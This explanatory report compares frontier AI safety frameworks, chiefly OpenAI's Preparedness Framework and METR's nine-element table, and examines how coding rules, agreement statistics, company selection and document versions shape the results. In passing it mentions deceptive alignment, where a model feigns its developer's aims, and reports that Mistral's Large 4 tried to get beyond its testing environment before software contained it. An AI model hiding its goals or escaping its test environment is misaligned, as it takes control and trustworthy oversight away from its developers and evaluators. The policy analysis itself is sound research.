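# Comparing frontier AI safety frameworks element by element, and how coding choices shape the result

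## What safety frameworks are and how they are compared

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of AI models states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" means at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review advised by an international panel, describes these frameworks as accounts of the tests and protective measures that developers intend to adopt as their models improve. Developers use different names for documents that serve this purpose. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Magic an AGI Readiness Policy and xAI a Risk Management Framework.

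Since 2024 several groups of researchers have compared these documents to find what they have in common. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in an early example, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Such comparisons usually end in a table, which depends heavily on decisions the researchers made before filling it in.

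### One framework from threat to decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) shows how the parts of a framework fit together. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, OpenAI can measure it, nobody could cause the same harm with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

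For biological weapons, for example, the threat is a person who wants to make one but lacks the skill. OpenAI turns this into a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the higher Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it completes the whole engineering of a regulated or novel biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

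OpenAI requires different safeguards at each threshold. At High, it requires model weight security and deployment mitigations. Model weight security means measures against theft or leakage of a model's trained parameters, since anyone who steals them can run the model without its protections. Deployment mitigations are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a released model, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring requests and checking customers' identities. They must be in place before release outside the company. At Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

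To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have done so. It can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. Staff report the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it also judges whether the planned safeguards are enough. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

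OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must disclose the change publicly, judge that the overall risk is not meaningfully higher, and stay more protective than the other developer.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI placed a model at a Critical threshold for the first time, in cybersecurity, and said that this called for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Two days later it released the model with strengthened protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In mid-August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

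### From voluntary papers to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024, when governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. In its press release, the UK government stressed a further pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all, in the extreme, if companies could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's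 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the total is now 20.

The promise had a visible effect. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. Still, the 20 signatories outnumber the published frameworks in any comparison researchers have made.

Law came next, and the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the two main texts. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must cover the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's equivalent is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act and applies to companies that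 choose to sign it. Signatories undertake to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Elsewhere, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary.

As a result, a developer may now have more than one relevant document. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The two documents overlap, but OpenAI warns in the newer one that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the newer document, does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power.

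### Who wants a comparison

The obvious readers of these comparisons are legislators and officials. When they draft a rule, they want to know which duties companies have already accepted, because a rule that matches common practice is easier to meet and harder to oppose. METR's December edition helps them by printing passages from the Californian and European texts next to company passages on the same subject.

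Researchers tend to look for gaps and for changes over time. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, reports that no single company adopts all of the stronger commitments found in the industry, and that some commitments appear to have weakened without clear justification.

The companies also read one another's frameworks. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's practice, and that a framework from Meta informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. This is not quite evidence that developers use the comparisons, but it does mean that some of the similarities a comparison finds will come from borrowing.

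### Documents into numbers

A common-element comparison has five steps. Researchers first choose the companies and documents to compare, which make up the comparison set. Because companies keep revising their documents, the researchers fix the version of each one as of a single day, the snapshot date. They then list the elements to look for in every framework, such as model weight security. Next, they code the documents, which means reading each one and assigning it a value on each element. Finally, they count the coded values.

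Three invented companies are enough to show the procedure. The table gives what each says on two elements, with two codes after each passage.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Model weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | "If an untrained person can grow a pathogen in our test laboratory with a model's help, we will release it only to customers whose identity we have checked." Yes; 2 | "Weights stay on machines with no internet connection, and an outside firm inspects these every year." Yes; 2 |
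| Birch | "We will add safeguards if a model becomes dangerously capable in biology." Yes; 1 | "We protect our weights with strong security." Yes; 1 |
| Cedar | Nothing. No; 0 | "We take suitable steps against the theft of our models." Yes; 1 |
| Total | 2 of 3 companies; 3 of 6 points | 3 of 3 companies; 4 of 6 points |

The "yes" or "no" is a presence code, which records whether the element appears in the document. The number is a graded code, which records on a scale how fully the document meets a criterion. Here, 0 means the document does not address the criterion, 1 means it makes a general statement, and 2 means it makes a commitment specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the company had kept it.

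Under the presence codes, model weight security is universal, meaning that coders marked it present in every framework, and a summary could fairly report that all three developers commit to it. The graded codes give it two thirds of the possible points, because Birch and Cedar promise very little. Both totals are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "3 of 3" cannot tell Alder's annual inspection from Cedar's promise of suitable steps. The choice of companies also affects the result. Leaving out Cedar would make capability thresholds universal too, without any change to the frameworks.

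Birch's sentence on biology is hard to code because it is unclear whether "dangerously capable in biology" names a threshold. That depends on the codebook, the written rules that tell a coder which value to assign. Suppose the rule is "yes if the company names a level of model ability and ties a safeguard to it". One careful coder will accept Birch's phrase as a level of ability, and another will object that nobody could establish that a model had reached it. If the rule also requires the company to name a test or task that marks the level, Birch is coded "no" and the count falls from two companies to one.

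### Whether two coders would agree

Since rules leave room for judgement, researchers can have two people code the same documents separately and check how often they give the same value, which is called inter-coder agreement. The simplest measure is the share of matching decisions. If the coders differ only on Birch's threshold, they match on five of the six cells in the table, or 83 per cent.

That figure flatters them. Two people who answered "yes" to nearly everything without reading would also match most of the time. Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, proposed a correction in 1960 that is now standard. Cohen's kappa is the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that they could have achieved beyond chance:

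κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching decisions, and pₑ is the share that would match if each coder kept his or her own proportion of yeses but scattered them at random. For yes-or-no codes, if one coder says yes in a share *a* of cases and the other in a share *b*, then

pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

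In the invented table, the lenient coder says yes in five of the six cells and the strict coder in four. Chance agreement is therefore (5/6 × 4/6) + (1/6 × 2/6) = 22/36, or about 0.61, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.57. The coders agree well beyond chance, but the raw agreement of 83 per cent makes their agreement look stronger than it is. Six decisions are far too few for a trustworthy estimate.

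Kappa has a weighted version for graded codes, which counts a disagreement between 1 and 2 as smaller than one between 0 and 2. Unweighted kappa counts all disagreements equally.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most decisions, if they nearly always say yes. This matters for safety frameworks because coders tend to find most elements in most documents. Suppose two coders each make 60 yes-or-no decisions, covering 5 elements in 12 frameworks, and agree on 52 of them, or 87 per cent. If each said yes 30 times, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is a respectable 0.73. If each said yes 54 times, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.26. Statisticians have argued for decades over whether this is a defect of the measure or a fair warning that the coders have shown little ability to tell presence from absence. Readers therefore need the raw agreement, kappa and the number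 of yeses.

Kappa is undefined when both coders mark an element present in every framework, because pₒ and pₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa therefore cannot support the claim that a single element is universal. A reader who doubts the claim has to check the codebook and the passages the coders accepted as proof.

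## METR's table of nine common elements

METR has published four editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in August 2024, November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. The number of companies compared grew from three to twelve, while the list of elements hardly changed. The latest table therefore shows which of the elements METR first identified in three frameworks it also found in the other nine.

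### From three companies to twelve

In August 2024, METR compared the three detailed frameworks then available, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It listed eight components that all three contained and presented them as a fuller account of what companies had promised at the Seoul summit that May. A footnote mentioned Magic, a developer of coding models, whose policy METR thought relevant but did not compare.

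In November METR kept the same companies and the same eight components. Anthropic had revised its policy in October, so METR quoted the new text. In August METR had written that language models gave little more help with biological weapons than a search engine did. In November it replaced that comparison with OpenAI's finding that two new models could help experts plan known biological threats.

The larger change came in March 2025, when METR added nine frameworks, from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, and Cohere a supplier of AI systems to businesses. METR set out to learn whether the new frameworks had the components it had already identified. It did not set out to find components that they shared and the original three lacked. It renamed "covered threat models"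 as "capability thresholds" and split the component on halting into two, one for deployment and one for development, which brought the total to nine elements.

The summary of the March edition still contains traces of the earlier report. After naming all twelve companies, METR recalls what it had found in the original three, then switches to the present tense and describes thresholds, safeguards and halting conditions as features of "the policies". Near the end it writes that "all three policies express intentions to explore accountability mechanisms". The 2024 version of that sentence had "the frameworks" as its subject, so METR seems to have added the number to make clear which companies it meant. Even so, a hurried reader could take most of the passage for a finding about all twelve companies.

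In December 2025, METR kept the same twelve companies and nine elements, read newer versions of several frameworks, and added the Californian and European legal texts.

### What METR looks for

METR defines each element in a sentence. Capability thresholds, model weight security and deployment mitigations have their usual meanings, and the other six definitions are paraphrased here. Conditions for halting deployment are a commitment to stop deploying models if a worrying capability emerges before adequate safeguards are ready. Conditions for halting development are the same commitment applied to building the model. Full capability elicitation is an intention to test a model in a way that brings out everything it can do. Timing and frequency of evaluations means concrete timelines for testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Accountability is an intention to set up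 internal and external oversight of how the company carries out its framework, and updating is an intention to revise the framework periodically as the company learns more.

Elicitation matters because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in a test, even though a user may later find a way around the refusals. To avoid underestimating the model, testers can train the refusals out of a test copy or give the model tools, such as the ability to run code. METR separates development from deployment because a model can be dangerous before release. A thief could take its weights, and some problems may come to light only during training. One of these is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others.

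The definitions vary in strictness. METR requires a "commitment" for the two halting elements but only an "intention" for elicitation, accountability and updating. A company can therefore earn a yes on updating by stating what it plans to do, but it has to make a promise to earn one on halting, at least if the coder follows the wording.

### Quotations without a codebook

For each element, METR gives a definition, a short explanation with references to research, and passages from each company's framework, usually with page numbers. These quotations are the best feature of the report, because a reader who doubts that Amazon has a policy on weight security can look at the passage METR relied on and decide whether it is enough.

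A "no" is harder to check than a "yes" because there is no passage to quote when a coder finds nothing, so a reader who doubts it has to read the whole framework. METR acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote, where it warns that a gap between a company's policy and the law does not necessarily mean the company has broken the law, partly because METR may have overlooked something.

METR publishes no codebook beyond its one-sentence definitions. It does not mention a second coder, report inter-coder agreement, or give a rule for borderline cases. For example, its definition of accountability covers "both internal and external" oversight, but METR does not explain how it would code a company with an internal board and no outside reviewer. Its definition of timing calls for "concrete timelines", but METR does not say whether a promise to test "on an ongoing basis" is concrete enough.

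In its commentary, METR draws some of the distinctions that a codebook would settle. It notes, for example, that some companies without frontier models of their own, such as Magic, promise intensive testing only once their models come close to the frontier, and that Anthropic, in the version METR read, treated cyberattacks as a capability to investigate and had not yet set a threshold for them. Neither distinction appears in the table, where Magic gets the same yes on the timing of evaluations as a company that already tests every new model.

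### The twelve companies on a grid

METR's table lists companies beside each element. The grid below shows the same December 2025 information with a row for each company. A dagger marks a cell that METR changed after March 2025.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Weight security | Deployment mitigations | Halting deployment | Halting development | Elicitation | Evaluation timing | Accountability | Updating | Total |
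|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes† | Yes | Yes | 9 |
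| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes† | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes† | No | No | No† | Yes† | Yes | 6 |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes† | No | No | Yes† | Yes | 5 |
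| Total | 9 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 89 |

Of the 108 cells, 89 (82 per cent) are marked yes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. The other six companies account for all 19 noes and have 35 of a possible 54 yeses, or 65 per cent.

Companies with the same total can also have different elements, which a ranking by total would not show. Naver and NVIDIA both have five elements, but they share only the three that every company has. Naver adds a condition for halting deployment and a timetable for evaluations, while NVIDIA adds weight security and a condition for halting development.

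Elicitation and halting development have the lowest counts, at seven and eight companies. They are the only two elements for which METR quotes the European code but nothing from California's Senate Bill 53. With only nine elements, this may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with legislators writing into law what companies already do.

METR's decision to split the halting component also affects the counts. Six companies have conditions for halting both deployment and development, five have conditions for only one, and Cohere has neither. If METR had kept the single component it used in 2024, the count would have been 11 of 12 if either condition were enough, or 6 of 12 if both were required.

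### What changed between March and December

In March 2025, METR had marked 84 cells yes. By December, it had changed six cells from no to yes and one from yes to no. In March, updating was the only element marked yes for every company. Deployment mitigations joined it when Cohere's cell changed to yes, and accountability did when xAI's and NVIDIA's cells changed.

Comparing these two editions is a rough substitute for the missing second coder. METR gave the same value both times in 101 of the 108 cells (94 per cent), a kappa of about 0.80, which would be good agreement between two people working separately. But whoever filled in the December table could presumably see the March one, and some of the documents had changed in between, so the figure is weak evidence of what an independent reader would have found.

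Three of the seven changes seem to have come from xAI replacing a draft framework with a finished one. The other four concern Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA, which had probably left their texts alone while METR read them differently the second time. METR quotes several of the same passages from these companies, from the same pages, in both editions, and in December it still quotes Meta describing its framework as a first iteration. All four changes went from no to yes, as one would expect when someone rereads a document more closely. A written coding rule would let a reader tell whether METR had corrected an oversight or relaxed its standard.

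### METR's caveat and where it appears

In both twelve-company editions, METR warns that "each policy is unique and reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management", and that some differ substantially from others. It notes, for example, that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophe, and that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical test scores to assess their models.

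A second table in the March edition, which lists the threats each framework covers, supports this. Anthropic's are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that does AI research. Cohere's include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code, and METR explains in a footnote that Cohere's framework is about risks to its business customers. Both companies have a yes for deployment mitigations, but they are mostly trying to prevent different things.

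The caveat is easy to miss because METR put it in the introduction in March and left it out of the summary, the part people are most likely to read and repeat. METR also generalizes beyond its table in the conclusion of the December edition, writing that "nearly every policy" describes capability thresholds when the count is nine of twelve. It then describes the steps that follow once a model reaches a threshold, without mentioning that it coded Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA as having no thresholds. Someone who quotes only the summary or the conclusion will repeat the similarities without the caveat.

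### From shared elements to aligned policies

A reader who sees a grid that is 82 per cent full may conclude that the developers' policies are aligned, in the sense that the companies have accepted much the same duties. METR does not assert this. It describes the report as "descriptive, not prescriptive", and its caveat points the other way. Still, the conclusion is tempting, and officials looking for common ground have a reason to draw it. It depends on four premises:

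1. The documents represent the developers that the reader has in mind.
2. The versions that METR read are the ones in force.
3. The nine elements cover what matters in a safety framework, and the companies do not share them merely because of how METR chose them.
4. A yes stands for the same commitment in every framework.

The grid has rows only for companies that published a framework, and it omits IBM and Samsung, which METR says have published similar documents. Adding one developer that has published nothing, as a row of nine noes, would reduce the share of yeses to 89 of 117, or 76 per cent, and leave no universal elements. The grid may also undercount yeses. METR points out that a company may cover parts of accountability, such as internal governance, in a separate policy, so a no may only mean that the company wrote something down elsewhere. Even a complete set of documents would show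 what developers have published, which is not the same as the "current practices" METR hoped in March to give insight into.

METR's table describes the frameworks as they stood in December 2025, and companies, including OpenAI, continue to revise them. The similarities may well survive these revisions, but claiming that the policies are aligned today requires checking the current texts.

METR chose its components because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had them. Those three companies' 27 yeses out of 27 therefore follow largely from how METR made the list, although they do show that later revisions kept every element. The results for the other nine companies are more informative. They have 62 yeses out of 81, or 77 per cent, up from 57, or 70 per cent, in March. These high figures are evidence that the newer frameworks follow the pattern of the older ones. They are weaker evidence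 that the companies reached the same view independently, since many of them were writing to fulfil the same pledge, made at Seoul, and had the earlier frameworks to work from.

The same origin limits how much disagreement the grid can show. METR says that reliance on numerical test scores sets xAI and Magic apart, but the grid has no column for it. METR also notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. None of the nine elements records whether a company has said how much risk it will accept, so two companies could have all nine while tolerating very different chances of catastrophe.

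The remaining premise concerns what a yes means. Under halting deployment, Microsoft gets a yes for promising to pause when it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, and xAI gets one for setting maximum scores on two tests. These may be equally good safeguards, but they are different commitments. A researcher can address gaps in the other premises by adding companies, reading newer versions or lengthening the list of elements, but none of these would fix this problem. Even if all 108 cells held a yes, the companies could still have promised very different things, and a reader would have to go back to the quotations to find out.

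## Which companies and documents are compared

How well the twelve companies in METR's grid represent AI developers in general depends on the rule METR used to choose them. That rule also affects the headline figure, the share of yeses, which is 100 per cent for the three companies METR began with and 49 per cent if the grid includes every company that promised a framework at Seoul.

### Four rules for choosing companies

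A researcher can include every company that signed the Seoul commitments, every company that has published a framework, the companies with the most capable models, or the companies legally required to have a framework. The choice should depend on the research question. Someone checking whether companies kept the Seoul commitments needs to include all the signatories, while someone studying how companies write frameworks needs only those that have written one.

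METR chose companies that had published frameworks, which suits a report built on quotations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at the research non-profit SaferAI, assesses the same twelve companies and describes them as those that fulfilled the Seoul commitment to publish. It includes all twelve so that smaller companies can contribute to the picture of good practice.

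The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade companies on safety, covers the market leaders instead. The institute looks for companies that have released the most capable models, or once did and still invest in new ones, and it wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Using a public leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026, it chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Only five of these nine are in METR's grid.

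A set of companies chosen by market position changes as the market does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered eight companies and did not include Mistral. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more round in the 2026 edition because of its sustained investment in research, although it had no model in the top ten when the companies were chosen.

None of these three comparisons uses the law to select companies, although the Future of Life Institute gives its graders the relevant legal provisions for reference. Selecting companies this way would be fairly easy under California's Senate Bill 53, which requires the companies it covers to publish their frameworks. It would be harder under the European code because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, signatories supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, so a researcher could know that a company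 has a framework and still be unable to read it.

### The same grid under different rules

The table below applies different rules to METR's December 2025 codes. A company without a framework in METR's grid counts as a "no" on all nine elements.

| Comparison set | Companies | Yeses | Share | Universal elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original three | 3 | 27 of 27 | 100% | 9 |
| All publishers | 12 | 89 of 108 | 82% | 3 |
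| Future of Life Institute's market leaders | 9 | 42 of 81 | 52% | 0 |
| All Seoul signatories | 20 | 89 of 180 | 49% | 0 |

Only the row for the twelve publishers uses METR's own comparison set from that edition. METR does not code companies that have not published a framework. Neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute calculated the two lowest figures, which depend on the assumption that a company without a framework has none of the elements.

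The 49 per cent figure is defensible as a count of what companies have publicly promised in a framework. Its weakest point is the coding of IBM and Samsung. Without those two companies, the figure is 89 of 162, or 55 per cent.

As a count of what companies do, 49 per cent is far too precise, because a company may test its models carefully without publishing anything about it. If all eight signatories outside the grid had all nine elements in place internally, the total would be 161 of 180, or 89 per cent. The gap of 40 percentage points comes entirely from assumptions about those eight companies.

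### Why publishers resemble one another

Comparing only companies that have published a framework makes the industry look more uniform than it may be, because the companies most likely to differ are less likely to publish one.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that ten of twenty developers use capability thresholds when they decide whether to release a model. Nine of those ten publish a framework, as do three of the other ten. A researcher who reads all twelve frameworks will find thresholds in nine of them, or 75 per cent, although only half of the developers use them. METR's real count for capability thresholds is also nine of twelve. If that count is accurate, the share among all twenty signatories could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent.

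One reason to expect this kind of bias is that a company normally writes a framework because it accepts, at least in public, that its models could become catastrophically dangerous. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is more sceptical. According to Reuters' *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, he called American executives' recent warnings of an existential threat self-serving. If a company is missing from the grid because it doubts the danger, its disagreement is left out entirely instead of being recorded as a "no".

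The other reason is the shared pledge. Signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and could define them by model capabilities, among other ways. A company that kept the pledge therefore had a reason to include thresholds even if it would not have thought of them itself.

### The signatories that had not published

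METR's separate list of published documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI (China), Inflection AI (United States), Mistral, and the Technology Innovation Institute (a research centre in Abu Dhabi). Together with IBM, Samsung and the twelve publishers, they make up the twenty signatories. An earlier version of the list also included NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, so companies do move from one group to the other.

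Few of these companies seem to have published a framework since. Stelling and colleagues name the same six companies in a text that also mentions Anthropic's February 2026 revision. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai had still not published one. It did not assess 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so their status then is less certain.

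Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing a safety framework. They and Z.ai have signed a Chinese pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, which asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. Despite its name, the pledge is a list of shared aims and does not specify what Alibaba or DeepSeek will do if a particular model proves dangerous. The Future of Life Institute records all three companies as having no public safety framework.

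### What a missing framework proves

Mistral is the clearest test of whether a company's silence about a safety measure should be coded as the absence of that measure. It came last in the 2026 index. AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports Mistral's argument that the index suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral's reason was that the businesses using open-weight models decide how to deploy them and can build their own safety controls. It also said that it complies with the EU AI Act.

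The argument about open weights does not explain the missing document. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, as AFP points out, and all three placed higher. Meta also has a framework that covers open-weight releases. Under it, safeguards should withstand realistic attacks, which for these releases include users changing a model's behaviour by training it further.

Mistral's point about European law is harder to dismiss, because the company has signed the EU code and so may have given the AI Office a framework that outsiders cannot see. There is also some evidence of safety work. When Mistral announced its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, it told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. Some cybersecurity experts and state authorities will test a version with fewer safety barriers before the full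 release on 27 October.

Coding Mistral as "no" on every element would therefore probably understate what it does. But with a framework, outsiders would also have known in advance which test result would stop the release, and that matters more for a model whose weights Mistral cannot take back. Mistral is not a marginal case either, since it describes Large 4 as significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the United States or Europe.

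The Future of Life Institute warns against judging evidence about Chinese companies by American and European expectations, which emphasise voluntary self-governance and public documents. Chinese rules on generative AI, for instance, require providers to remove unlawful content, retrain models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities. A company that must already do these things has less need to promise them in a framework. However, the institute notes that these rules are not directly about catastrophic risks, so they are weak grounds for changing a no to a yes on METR's elements.

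Signatures on an open letter also give some evidence of company leaders' attitudes. In October 2025, Z.ai's chief executive signed a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute found no signatures from the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which have detailed frameworks.

A published framework can also overstate what a company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. They accept that their scores may be too low for companies that do more than they publish and too high for companies that do less. They argue that companies ought to document the scored practices publicly. That is reasonable for judging accountability, but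 a missing document is still not evidence about what happens inside a company.

### Documents that are hard to classify

After choosing which publishers to include, a researcher still has to decide which of their documents count as safety frameworks, and titles are little help. METR says IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks, so it leaves IBM out. Samsung has published a document called a safety framework, but it covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another product. METR lists it separately without explaining why, but presumably models small enough for a phone are too far from the frontier to raise the same concerns.

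METR includes NVIDIA's "Frontier AI Risk Assessment" in its comparison, and the content supports that choice. Although the title suggests the result of a single study, the document sets out a method for future models, much like the other frameworks. It lists potential risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and sorts models into risk categories by their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy.

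Cohere's document is the most awkward case because it is mainly about risks to business customers. Cohere considered some of the more extreme threats but deliberately left them out. Stelling and colleagues quote its explanation that studies of radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks are still "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". METR excluded IBM because IBM's document is not a framework for severe risks, and the same reason could arguably apply to much of Cohere's. The case for including it is that Cohere presents it as a framework for frontier models, and that a reasoned refusal to cover a threat is useful information in a comparison.

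A stricter rule might include only documents that focus on catastrophic harm, which would remove Cohere and NVIDIA. METR's grid would then have 80 yeses in 90 cells, or 89 per cent instead of 82. Capability thresholds, weight security, conditions for halting deployment and evaluation timing would each appear in nine of the ten remaining frameworks. Removing the two least typical documents makes the rest look more alike, for the same reason that leaving out companies without a published framework does.

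A company may now have two candidate documents for one row, because some companies publish a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute used both, and also used two documents for Meta. For OpenAI, it listed only the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

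The choice of document can change what a comparison finds. The Responsible Scaling Policy that METR read had no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's compliance framework has two, one for models that give meaningful assistance and one for models that carry out complete operations autonomously. Anthropic would get a yes for having capability thresholds under either document, but a table of the threats each company covers would depend on which one was used.

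Under presence codes, one relevant passage in any document is enough for a yes, so reading more documents can only add yeses, which favours companies that publish a lot. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues abandoned that approach partly because it could favour larger companies, and partly because a report on one model may describe something the company did once and does not plan to repeat.

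Compliance documents do not have that second defect, and they may bind a company more tightly than a voluntary policy. Under Senate Bill 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as one. Combining a compliance framework and a voluntary policy in one row therefore mixes promises a company could be fined for breaking with promises it may be free to drop. A researcher who reads both should record which document each yes came from.

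## Which version of each framework is compared

A comparison of safety frameworks is accurate only for its snapshot date. Six of the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 grid have since replaced the framework that METR read, and those six companies account for 47 of the grid's 89 yeses.

### The versions METR read and their successors

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of all twelve frameworks from company websites and the Internet Archive. The table compares the versions in METR's December edition with the newest ones in this collection, which runs to September 2026.

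| Company | Version METR read | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | Same |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Magic | 1.0 (July 2024) | Same |
| Naver | First version (June 2024) | 2.0 (July 2026) |
| Meta | 1.1 (February 2025) | 2, under a new title (April 2026) |
| G42 | February 2025 | Same |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Same |
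| Microsoft | 1 (February 2025) | February 2026 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Same |
| xAI | August 2025 | June 2026, under a new title |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Same |

METR's index of frameworks, *Published company policies*, confirms that version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework is the newest and lists four other versions from 2026. The entry for OpenAI is the most likely to be out of date, because the press reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. xAI was the first to revise its framework, on 30 December 2025, so METR's row for xAI was out of date by the end of the month it was published.

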